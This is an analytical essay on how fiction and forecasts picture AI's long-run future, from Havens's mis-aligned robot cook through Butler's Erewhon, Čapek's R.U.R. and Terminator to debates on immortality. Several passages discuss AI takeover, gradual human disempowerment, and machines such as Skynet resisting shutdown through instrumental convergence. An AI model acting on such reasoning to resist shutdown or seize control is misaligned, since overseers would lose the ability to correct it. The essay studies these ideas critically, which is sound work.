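# Robot rule or enhanced humans: how fiction is used to think about the long-run future of AI

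## The two pictures of the future and the uses of stories about them

People have told stories about intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces them back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus builds golden handmaidens to help in the forge. More recently, novelists, philosophers, economists and forecasters have used such stories to think about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this writing pictures either a future in which machines rule or replace people, or one in which people use technology to become healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. Writers usually present the first as a dystopia, an imagined society far worse than the present one, and the second as a utopia, one far better.

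John C. Havens, a writer on technology and well-being, put the two pictures side by side in his popular book *Heartificial Intelligence* (2016). Penguin's description of the book contrasts "a dystopia of robot dominance" with a utopia in which people enhance their natural abilities and become a "long-lived, super-intelligent, and caring species". Its description of the paperback, which came out four months later, refers to "robotic and corporate dominance" instead. The addition of "corporate" matters because people run corporations, so if a few companies control a society through their machines, the machines do not control it.

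### A robot cook and a missing chicken

Each chapter of the book opens with a short fictional scene that makes one possibility concrete. In "Mandating Morals – 2037", which Havens released in *Excerpt, Heartificial Intelligence*, a fictional version of the author visits his son Richard at work. Richard is a vice-president at Moralign, a company that programs human values into other firms' robots and tests them before they go on sale. The company is testing Spat, a five-foot kitchen assistant for elderly people living at home. Spat scans the fridge, finds chicken and picks a chicken recipe. One of Richard's colleagues then removes the chicken, all the other meat and the tofu, and a furry test machine that moves like a cat wanders in.

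A kitchen cabinet still holds a tin of cat food. The engineers have made sure it is mostly chicken, to see whether it ends up in the curry, but Spat reads the label, puts the food in a bowl and gives it to the cat. While the vegetables cook, the robot contacts neighbouring kitchen robots about chicken and checks delivery times. When the timer for the meat goes off, Spat turns round, picks up the cat and drops it in the hot pan. The sprinklers come on, and Richard explains that Spat mistook the test machine for a real cat, and therefore for a source of meat.

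Richard has already explained that Moralign uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system infers people's goals from what they do instead of following written rules. He also mentions "degeneracy", which means that many different goals fit the same observed behaviour. If a household cooks chicken and never cooks the cat, its behaviour fits both "do not harm pets" and "use chicken whenever there is chicken", and nobody can tell the two apart until the chicken runs out. Havens does not spell this out, but degeneracy is the best explanation of the accident that the scene provides. Researchers call the general problem alignment: getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, or good goals generally.

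Havens explained the purpose of the scene in *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens*, an interview with Bob Beard of Project Hieroglyph, which uses science fiction to imagine better futures and ways to reach them. Havens says that a robot needs to be taught explicitly that a pet cat is not a substitute for chicken. His larger aim is to get readers to examine their own values. The book's central question is "How will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?", and near the end Havens provides a questionnaire for tracking twelve values that psychologists have found across cultures. He worries that companies will otherwise infer people's values only from their outward behaviour.

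This particular mistake is dated, since any current chatbot will answer that pets are not food. The scene still works as an illustration, but it fits the choice on the cover surprisingly poorly. The horrible result comes from a machine doing what its instructions amount to. Spat doesn't want power or wish anyone harm, and nobody in the scene lives longer or thinks faster.

### Who holds power, and what becomes of people

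The choice between robot dominance and an enhanced humanity combines two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is who holds decisive power, and the second is what becomes of human bodies and minds. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, treats machine takeover and the future of human evolution as separate themes.

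AI takeover is the usual term for a future in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive power. Most takeover stories involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Many also involve a revolt, but a takeover does not require one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the machines need not be conscious or hostile either. A firm that waits for slow human managers loses business to one that lets software decide, so people may hand over power gradually, with sensible reasons at each step. Growiec and Prettner expect the result to be irreversible. In their baseline case, "cornucopia", a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for the good of humanity. If the AI is misaligned, takeover can instead end in human extinction, immediately or much later.

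Human enhancement means using technology to raise human abilities, health or lifespan above the normal range. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer so that it runs as software. Thelot describes the hope of freeing the mind from the body as part of a "techno-utopian dream" and links it to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil (*The AI Apocalypse*, 2026).

| Future | Who holds power | What becomes of human bodies and minds |
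|---|---|---|
| Hostile machine rule | Machines whose goals conflict with human welfare | Survivors may stay as they are |
| Kind machine rule | Machines that look after people | Ordinary or enhanced, perhaps by choice |
| Enhanced humans in charge | Everyone, or only those with access to enhancement | Longer lives and greater abilities |
| Uploading | Open: the uploads, or whoever owns the computers | Minds run as software |
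| Replacement | Machines | People die out or dwindle away |

The rows can combine. Kind machines could rule over enhanced people, and uploads could live under hostile machines. Enhancement can also produce a dystopia without robot rulers. In Joshua T. Calvert's 2026 novel *Singularity*, an "Enhanced" elite governs and regards everyone else as "surplus people", according to Kirkus Reviews. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) records a similar warning about an elite of "super humans" who dominate an underclass of normal people.

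*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement" for something much milder. Its "replacement doctrine" is the forecast that AI will automate a large share of human tasks without reshaping or ending civilization. People would stay in power and keep the bodies they have, which makes this a sixth future and the least dramatic. The other two doctrines are directly about power. One is the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overwhelm every rival. The other is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and face extinction or permanent disempowerment.

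The forecast about the first builder also shows that "alignment" is ambiguous. A system that faithfully pursues its owner's goals is aligned in one sense, even if its owner is a tyrant. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) includes this case among the standard dystopias, with a ruthless few holding power through robot armies and personalized propaganda. The other dystopia is misaligned superintelligence that makes the planet uninhabitable. The utopias include machines that serve human interests and machines with which people merge. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how people focus on such extremes and neglect everything between them.

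Power comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between individuals' control over their lives, the control that organisations and governments have, and humanity's control over its future. People can lose any one of these and keep the others. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, which is easy to miss in a table with a column for "who holds power".

### Four pairs of hope and fear

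Hopes and fears about AI are harder to separate than the two pictures suggest. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works to identify four hopes, each with a parallel fear, and argues that the notion of control mediates between hope and fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain the pairs one by one in *Scary Robots*, a paper on a British opinion survey.

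The hope for immortality is that AI will transform medicine and keep people alive far longer, perhaps for ever. The corresponding fear, inhumanity, is that someone who keeps altering their body to stay alive may become more machine than human and lose their identity. Both appear in the headline of a novel review in Scientific American, *Tiny Robots Render People Immortal but Destroy What Makes Us Human*. Control here means control over oneself, including the ability to stop altering one's body.

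The hope for ease, a life without drudgery, is paired with the fear of obsolescence, of being out of work and of no use. The same machine that relieves one person of a dull task may leave another without a living if an employer gives it the entire job.

Another hope is gratification, in which AI might become the perfect friend or satisfy any other desire. The matching fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. This could happen while people were still in command of the machines, if they lost some control over their own wants and habits.

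Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, mainly through new means of defence. Uprising is the fear that this power will turn against them. Control has its most literal meaning here, which is whether the weapons follow their owners' orders.

Cave and Dihal explain the pairing in a sentence that Cave and colleagues quote: "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." In the case of uprising, people want machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", as Cave and Dihal put it in their earlier essay, but a machine able enough to be the ideal soldier may also be able to refuse orders. Dihal makes the same argument in a lecture, saying that the humanlike qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes would also let them choose not to.

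That argument fits the other pairs less well. A perfect companion alienates its owner from other people by doing exactly what the owner asks, and a factory robot makes a worker obsolete by obeying the factory's owner. In those cases, people fear each other, or their own weakness, more than disobedient machines.

Other evidence also suggests that control matters to how people judge AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* reports on four workshops, held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts. A core theme was that people judge AI well or badly according to how much control they think they have over it. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles identified control and its loss as a recurring motif in films about AI. All of this evidence, like Cave and Dihal's pairs, describes the English-speaking West and may not hold elsewhere.

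The two questions about power and human change don't cover all the pairs. Immortality and inhumanity concern bodies and minds, while dominance and uprising concern power. Ease and gratification, with their corresponding fears, concern how people spend their days and with whom. A kind machine ruler could provide comfort and company for everyone, and a reader might still find the result empty.

### Five uses of a story

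Avin surveys methods for exploring AI futures, including novels, films, expert books, opinion surveys, trend lines, workshops, video games and role-play, and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. How much a weakness matters depends on what the story is for. Writers on AI use stories for at least five purposes: to illustrate an idea, test a value, forecast, test a plan and persuade.

Illustration is the least demanding use of these stories. An illustration doesn't have to come true, and it succeeds if it helps a reader picture a possibility they could not picture before. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people, mainly to answer the "but how?" that comes up in policy debates. It separates deaths that no one intended from deaths intended by a state, an institution,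 an individual or the AI itself. Only the last of these five routes is the robot revolt of the films. Illustrations can still mislead. Avin describes a pressure to embody, in which storytellers like AI with a body, and this distracts audiences from algorithms and networks that have none. Spat is memorable partly because it is a pear-shaped chef with a claw, and the same error would be harder to stage in software that ranks job applicants.

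People can test a value with a thought experiment, an imagined case they use to find out what they believe or value, or whether a principle holds. The paperback description of Havens's book is full of small ones. For example, is a companion robot acceptable for a lonely old person but not for a toddler? Only the user's age has changed, so a reader who accepts the robot in one case but not the other has learned that age matters to them. The thought experiment succeeds if readers find out which feature changes their judgement, and they may legitimately reach different answers. A ZDNet reviewer quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *Heartificial Intelligence* thought Havens wanted readers to find their own answers.

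Growiec and Prettner do something similar with equations. They imagine a planner who acts for all humanity and weighs a vastly richer world against a risk of extinction. If there is a ceiling on how much good extra wealth can do a person, the planner will give up a great deal to reduce the risk and may prefer not to build the technology at all. Without a ceiling, the expected gains can outweigh the danger. The disagreement thus depends on an assumption about what wealth is worth. Novels seldom isolate one assumption so cleanly. In Calvert's *Singularity*, enhancement arrives together with an underclass and a predatory form of capitalism, so a reader's disgust at that society is weak evidence about enhancement itself.

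A forecast has to match events. A single forecast can be right by luck, so the better test is calibration over many. About 70 per cent of the things a forecaster calls 70 per cent likely should happen. Avin gives several reasons to expect fiction to forecast poorly. Novelists and scriptwriters have to entertain, which favours extremes, and neither audiences nor critics hold them to account for misleading people about the future. Books by experts contain better arguments, but Avin finds that their predictions also tend to fare poorly, because experts have only a partial view and trends change or end. Surveys record what experts believe, but the experts may all be wrong in the same way. A dated forecast can at least be proved wrong. Growiec and Prettner collect published dates for the arrival of AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, ranging from 2027, in the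 scenario *AI 2027*, to 2047.

A scenario, a step-by-step account of how a future could come about, is useful to planners when it shows them where their policy fails while it is still easy to change. But when one person writes the scenario, every character does what the author needs. Avin describes war games and related exercises that put participants in opposing roles, so that somebody has a reason to defeat the plan. These exercises take time, money and the right participants, and gaps in the players' knowledge can derail them. Avin nonetheless concluded that realistic role-play on AI was getting too little attention, and this conclusion led to a game called Intelligence Rising.

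People sometimes mistake a story for a plan that has already passed such a test. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which govern the robots in his fiction, appeared in a 100-page US Navy report. Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, found this "slightly terrifying" because the Laws are "a storytelling device".

A story meant to persuade succeeds when its audience changes its mind or acts, and it can succeed without being accurate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares rival accounts of AI that are meant to shape policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute foresees superhuman AI that threatens human survival, and calls for strict limits and global coordination. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to drive growth and human flourishing, and wants it freed from restrictions.

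Frightening stories can also serve the companies that build the technology. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote about GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that the writer Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated. Their version closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and safety problems. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions that people had used to help the events along. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that a scary one may be the best advertising available. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) is more favorable to alarming stories, at least those sold as fiction, arguing that they bring far-fetched fears into public discussion, where people can take up the credible ones and dismiss the rest.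 To do that, readers need to know what the writer made up or left out, which OpenAI did not disclose in its system card.

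## Machines as successors or as limbs: Butler's Erewhon and Čapek's R.U.R.

The English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand as a young man, farming sheep and writing for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived and, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, published an anonymous dialogue about it in the paper in 1862. He then applied the theory to machines, arguing in 1863 that they would replace people as the masters of the earth, and in 1865 that they were additions to the human body rather than rivals. He used both arguments in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the inhabitants fight a civil war over the question.

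### Darwin among the machines

The Press printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. Butler begins by arguing that all machinery descends from the lever, and that it took almost no time, compared with the slow change of plants and animals, to get from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day. He also suggests that machines go through a kind of selection, in which "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that fitness for their surroundings plays among organisms, since people copy the machines that serve them and drop the rest.

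Engineers also keep giving machines more of what Butler calls "self-regulating, self-acting power". He was probably thinking of devices such as the governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed without an attendant. He expects this power to become for machines what intellect is for people. If it keeps growing, he thinks, people will become the inferior race. The successors he imagines are nobler than we are and feel no envy, greed or guilt.

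The rest of the argument is about how people and machines depend on each other. People need machines, and every day more people spend their lives tending them. The machines rely on this work for fuel, repairs and, above all, reproduction, because one steam engine cannot build another. Butler infers that the machines will look after us because we are useful to them, as we look after horses and dogs, and that we shall probably be better off tame than we are wild.

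After that, his call for "war to the death" against every machine is odd. To anyone who objects that people can no longer live without machines, he answers that the objection proves the servitude has already begun. This is unfair, because it makes every reply except destroying the machines an admission of servitude. But it does raise a sensible question about what people would lose by giving machines up.

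### Extra limbs

Butler had returned to England by the time he wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"). The Press printed it on 29 July 1865, and *Canterbury Pieces* reprints it along with the earlier letter. Butler says that a previous correspondent of the paper, whom he does not identify as himself, was wrong to treat machines as creatures with identities of their own.

Butler argues that an animal's limbs change only by accident, over millions of years, whereas the ape that first picked up a stick acquired a limb on purpose. The stick helped it to walk upright, and later served as a weapon and a lever. In his account, human beings have since developed mostly by adding limbs and organs outside their bodies. He counts an umbrella as an organ, along with the pocket-book that stores a man's memories and the spectacles and false teeth he adds in old age. He calls the railway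 train "that seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". His name for an animal equipped in this way is a "vertebrate machinate mammal". He thinks the new limbs also change their owners, so that his contemporaries were shaped by the plough and the printing press as well as by their parents.

This is human enhancement without surgery, and Butler sees that it costs money. He says the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor. In his account, someone who can take a steamer from New Zealand to England whenever he likes has longer legs than someone who cannot, and the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms the world has ever seen. He is joking, at least partly, and adds that a man with the power of a thousand horses is more highly organised than a man with one, but not better. Still, Butler is already describing an enhanced elite like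 the one in Calvert's *Singularity*, though without genetic changes.

The trouble with the theory is that people control their limbs but not every machine they use. They more or less control an umbrella, but a train's five hundred passengers go where the railway company sends them. A loom may be a limb of the mill owner, but the worker who tends it all day has gained no limb and is closer to being part of the owner's. The two essays conflict less than Butler pretends, because the "slaves" of 1863 could be people who serve machines that extend other people's powers.

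### What the Erewhonians decide

In Butler's *Erewhon*, a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor had written a treatise against machines, and the traveller translates parts of it as "The Book of the Machines". Butler wrote this text by twice revising and enlarging his 1863 letter, and the professor has better answers than Cellarius had in the letter.

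One objection is that machines are not conscious. The professor replies that a mollusc has very little consciousness, and that its descendants had plenty of time to acquire more. Another objection is that machines do not reproduce, because people have to build them. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists.

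He doesn't expect a revolt. "Our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches," he writes, and the desires of people and machines will never clash sharply enough to cause a fight. He considers the reply that people would be happier under the machines, as Cellarius had claimed. He has no argument against it, and says only that he cannot bear the idea of anything surpassing his race, just as he could not bear to learn that his remote ancestors were not human. His case for destroying the machines ultimately rests on this feeling, and a reader who has accepted Darwin already knows that his remote ancestors were not human.

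Only one writer seriously tries to answer the professor, and he does so by arguing that machines are extra limbs. But he fears that machines may make life so easy that the human body withers away, leaving only a soul and some mechanism. Butler thus gives the man who likes machines the fear that Cave and Dihal call inhumanity, which they pair with the hope for immortality.

The professor wins, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after arguing for several years about a mangle, a set of rollers that washerwomen use to squeeze water out of clothes, which they finally rule dangerous. A long civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists win it by using every known improvement in weaponry and inventing several new weapons of their own. Butler plays this for laughs, but the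 difficulty is real, because people who want to give up a powerful technology may first have to defeat people who are still using it.

### Which steps survive

Butler's claim about how fast machines improve is the most solid. It was true in 1863 and has nothing to do with biology. But it shows less than he wants, because we can't infer from a rate of improvement where the improvement will stop, or whether machines will get better at making decisions as well as at pulling loads.

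The claim about selection is biological, and it weakens Butler's argument. If people keep only the machines that serve them, machines should come to serve people better, as sheepdogs did through breeding. To get a bad result, Butler needs cases in which a machine serves each buyer but harms buyers as a group. Growiec and Prettner describe one such case, in which a firm loses business if it waits for slow human managers. The professor comes close to this point when he says that the change will never rudely shock anyone's sense of what is due to them.

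The analogy with the clover and the bee shows that people can be part of the process by which machines multiply, but not that machines gain anything from it. "The machines are using us to reproduce" sounds sinister because we assume that someone is doing the using, and the analogy introduces that assumption without supporting it.

People can depend on machines whether or not the machines want anything, as a city depends on the pumps that supply its water. Dependence alone doesn't amount to rule, since people have depended on wheat for thousands of years without being governed by it. To get from dependence to rule, Butler needs the step about intellect, in which machines start making choices that people follow. The machines could then rule without wanting to, as long as people depended on them too much to overrule their choices.

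The claim that machines would treat us kindly is the weakest step in the argument. It depends entirely on their needing human help, and Butler himself says that they might one day develop reproductive organs. If they did, they would have no reason to keep us. The comparison with farm animals isn't very comforting either, since we eat them. Butler, who kept sheep, says that eating meat has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away.

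### From cheap workers to the last man

Butler's professor expected no fight, but the Czech writer Karel Čapek depicted one in his play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first performed in January 1921. The play is named after a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, and it introduced the word "robot". The word comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and according to Ćirković (2021), in *Robot at 100*, Čapek's brother Josef suggested it. The robots look like people, and the factory grows them from an artificial substance that behaves like living matter instead of building them from metal.

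The first step in R.U.R. is cheap labour. Old Rossum, the inventor, wanted to create a human being to show that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted a product, so he left out everything a worker does not need. Robots cost so little that no manufacturer can compete without them. Harry Domin, who runs the company, promises that goods will become almost free and nobody will have to work again. Čapek gives reasons for both steps, cheap workers and the end of human work, and an economist could follow his reasoning, given the large assumption that robots can do every job.

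Čapek's characters also argue about whether this was worth wanting. In a late scene, reprinted in the literary journal Blackbird (2022), Domin says he wanted to end the humiliating labour people had to endure. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that the shareholders never shared that dream: "They dream of dividends, and their dividends are the ruin of mankind."

Then people stop having children. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, explains that people lose the ability to reproduce when mechanization takes over basic human traits. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, writes that births stop "for unknown reasons". Bolton is closer to the text, where Dr Gall, one of the company's scientists, remarks that people have become superfluous and that nature almost seems to have taken offence. His remark is striking but doesn't give a cause. Birth rates do fall as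 countries grow richer, but no country's has fallen to zero. The plot needs this link so that humanity is doomed before the fighting starts.

The arming of the robots is much better motivated. Workers attack the robots that have taken their jobs, and the robots are given weapons to defend themselves. Governments then find that robots make good soldiers and fight wars with them. The universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, the manufacturers want more workers, and the governments want bigger armies. Busman, who handles the company's business affairs, says near the end that demand, not the managers, had always controlled output. Nobody in this part of the play is mad or unusually wicked, and nobody can stop alone. This is the most convincing part of the plot, and it doesn't require the robots to want anything.

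In R.U.R., Domin's wife Helena pities the robots and persuades Gall to make some of them more like people. One of these, Radius, tells her, "I want to be master over others." The robots revolt because a change made out of kindness gave them this desire, not because they became very capable. The play therefore doesn't support the view that capable machines will want power anyway, or the view that they won't.

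Helena also burns the only copy of Rossum's formula, in the hope that women will have children again if the factory has to close. This is a contrivance, since it requires the most valuable company in the world to keep its one essential document in a single manuscript. But it sets up a reply to Butler, whether or not Čapek meant one. Cellarius thought that the machines would treat us well because they could not reproduce without us. Čapek's robots cannot reproduce without us either, but they kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Mutual dependence protects people only if the other side understands it in time, and the robots understand it too late.

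In the last scene of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, two robots, a young man and a young woman, have fallen in love, and each offers to die for the other. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. The audience must take it on faith that they can have children. The introduction to the 1923 English edition takes the scene to mean that mankind is about to start afresh. Ćirković takes it to mean that our creations will succeed us, and welcomes this: "Something new and wonderful is happening in the universe." George Orwell, in a passage quoted by the Orwell Society, remembered a "horrible ending" in which the robots kill the last human being and announce that they will build many houses, just for the sake of building them. He had forgotten that Alquist survives, and apparently forgotten the lovers. Paul Selver's English translation also differed from the Czech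 original. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that it cut a robot called Damon, whom Kinyon considers central to the play's philosophical themes.

### What Čapek thought he had written

Čapek spent years correcting misreadings of *R.U.R.* After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, he replied in the Saturday Review that critics paid too much attention to the Robots. *RUR*, an online introduction to the play, quotes his reply: "I was much more interested in men than in Robots." He called his subject "the comedy of science", in which "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". He also said that all his characters were correct, including Domin, because technology does free people from drudgery, and Alquist, because it demoralizes them.

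By 1935 Čapek was more annoyed. After reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he replied in a newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He wrote that his robots came from chemistry, not cogwheels. The idea that machines might replace people, or might come to live, love or rebel, filled him with "outright horror", and he refused to take responsibility for it. He had meant to protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times", but people had responded by building mechanical robots.

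Čapek wrote the most famous robot revolt, but he did not believe that machines could revolt, because he thought life was a mystery that no engineer could assemble. Ćirković replies that life is very complicated biochemical machinery, so it doesn't matter what a robot is made of. That seems right to anyone who doesn't share Čapek's reverence for life, but the disagreement affects only the revolt and the last scene. Competition would still push manufacturers to buy cheap labour, and governments to buy cheap soldiers, whether the robots were made in a vat or a machine shop.

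### Whether to take the stories literally

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, thinks that people in AI have repeated the mistake of Čapek's critics on a grand scale. Heffernan argues that the idea that superintelligent machines might destroy us comes from fiction and has no scientific basis. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should "expect the machines to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*. Turing's wartime colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention we needed to make if it stayed docile, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Heffernan thinks that both men read figurative writing as a forecast, and that their successors turned it into a myth that serves the industry, because frightening talk about rogue machines draws attention away from concentrated wealth, surveillance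 and environmental damage.

Heffernan is right about Butler. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the coming triumph of the machines an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed for fun. He put it in the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible", and his target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler reasoned from nature to God. But he disowned only the view of machines as successors. In 1901 he wrote that the view of machines as limbs had eventually led him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he believed to be quite sound.

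Turing may still have been right, since a person can get an idea from a joke and then find reasons for it. His reasons were that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These reasons are thin, but they do not depend on *Erewhon*. Heffernan also quotes a warning from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that AI systems might resist shutdown and engage in deception. Researchers can test whether AI systems do these things, and the results will not depend on what Butler intended. The claim that worried scientists are displacing their guilt about the climate is much harder to test.

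Heffernan is more persuasive about what careless readers leave out. People who remember *R.U.R.* as a play about robots turning on their makers tend to forget the shareholders, who are the reason there are so many robots. But a literal reading can include the shareholders. The computer scientist Susan Stepney deliberately reads the play literally, as a built world with physical robots in it (*R.U.R. and the test of time*, 2019). Anyone who reads it this way has to ask who pays for the robots and who arms them. They are checking whether the imagined world is coherent, which is different from predicting that it will arrive.

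Many people who worry about AI takeover also dislike the comparison with films, for a different reason. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel, a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk does not look much like that, and that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity make the real concern sound ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious AI a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

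A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, collected these remarks and argued that they are mistaken. The worry about AI takeover is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Films about rogue AI rest on the same two ideas. The critics also misremember the plot. Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them. Very different goals can give a system the same reasons to stay switched on and to remove whatever might stop it, which researchers call instrumental convergence. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew for a similar reason.

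skluug concedes that the time travel is silly and that the war is too even, since a real superintelligence would probably not leave humanity a fighting chance. There is also disagreement about how a disaster would unfold. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article for Vox under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", based on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, as Matthews told it, AI systems gain influence by persuading people. Christiano answered that "influence" was meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

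skluug is right about the film's plot, and "it's nothing like Terminator" is a poor way to introduce the view that machines might kill everyone. But the two ideas the film shares with this view are very general. Havens's robot cook and the machines in *Erewhon* don't share their owners' goals either. The film adds a war with a starting date, and many researchers doubt that part. The resemblance also doesn't make the worry more likely to be true. Counting Skynet as evidence for it would be generalizing from fictional evidence, that is, treating invented events as observations. skluug comes close to this in writing that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity "because, in the future, AI might turn on humanity", although Butler told his story for fun and Čapek was horrified that anyone believed his.

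The comparison can also leave people watching for the wrong thing. Someone who has learned about AI takeover from *The Terminator* will look for a sudden attack by machines. Butler's professor thought there would be no such attack, and people waiting for one could live through the future he described without noticing anything wrong.

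## Very long lives: The Makropulos Case and The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant

Less than two years after the first performance of *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek turned to the other picture of the future, in which people live far longer. His play *Věc Makropulos*, best known in English as *The Makropulos Case*, opened in Prague in November 1922. Čapek took the idea from the biologist Élie Metchnikoff, who thought that people age because their bodies slowly poison themselves. If he was right, there might be an antidote, and the play is about a woman who has taken one. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams used the play to argue that it is good that people die. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, published a fable in 2005 in which ageing is a man-eating dragon, and the moral is that the dragon should be killed as soon as possible.

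### A singer aged 337

Emilia Marty is an opera singer who looks to be in her thirties. She interferes in an old lawsuit over an estate, knows things about the dead that nobody living should know, and badly wants a document among the papers. Hogan (2026), in *Věc Makropulos and the ownership of immortality*, explains that she is really Elina Makropulos, whose father, a physician and alchemist, made an elixir of life for the Emperor Rudolf II. When she was sixteen, she had to drink it first to prove that it was safe. She lay unconscious for a week, escaped with the formula, and has spent more than three hundred years as a singer under names with the initials E.M. The elixir is now wearing off, and she will die unless she takes it again.

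After her long life, Elina is bored, lonely and unkind, and sees no meaning in living, but she is afraid of dying. She spends a night with one of the litigants in exchange for the document, and his eighteen-year-old son, who also desires her, kills himself. When she has the formula, she no longer wants it. The other characters decline it one by one, and Krista, a young singer, burns it. Leoš Janáček turned the play into an opera and added Elina's death, which San Francisco Opera (2020) calls his most important invention.

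### Tedium, or someone else's future

Williams called his essay "The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality". The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 paper, later published in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (Fischer, 2016). In Fischer's summary of the essay, the heroine took the elixir at 42, is now 342, and refuses a second dose and dies. The change of age matters because Williams needs a woman whose character had already formed when she stopped ageing, which is hardly true of a girl of sixteen.

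Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live for ever. The person who lives on must be the same person who is now deciding, and the life ahead must appeal to that person given what they care about now. He also argues that categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to go on living. Conditional desires, such as those for food and shelter, do not, because they assume that the person will go on living.

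The argument is then a dilemma. If the woman's character stays as it was at 42, sooner or later everything that could happen to someone like her and mean something to her will have happened. Her categorical desires will run out, and she will become bored and indifferent. If her character instead changes so that new things keep interesting her, it is unclear why she should want that future now, since the survivor will have aims that she doesn't share. After enough changes, one may doubt whether the survivor is still the woman who wanted to live on. Williams thinks that an endless life would be meaningless for any creature like us, so better luck or better company would not have saved her.

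A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) includes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's objection that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. That seems right. If a woman can run out of reasons to live at 342, someone else can run out at 60, and neither has lived forever. The danger Williams describes is losing interest in everything, and whether a longer life must cause this is a separate question.

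Fischer thinks it need not. Williams writes as if an immortal would have to find one activity that never palls, but an endless life could mix friendship, family, work, art and sport, as a good mortal life does. It could include dull stretches too, since nobody thinks that dull stretches make a mortal life worthless. Fischer also distinguishes between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to conquer the fear, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb anything again. Bach's second partita for solo violin is different, at least for Fischer, who expects to go on enjoying it as long as the performances are reasonably spaced. Another example is André, a gourmet who once found his favourite goose liver, perfectly cooked, in a small town in the Swiss Alps. He stayed three more days and ordered it every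 evening. (Fischer has since learned how producers treat the geese, and regrets the example.)

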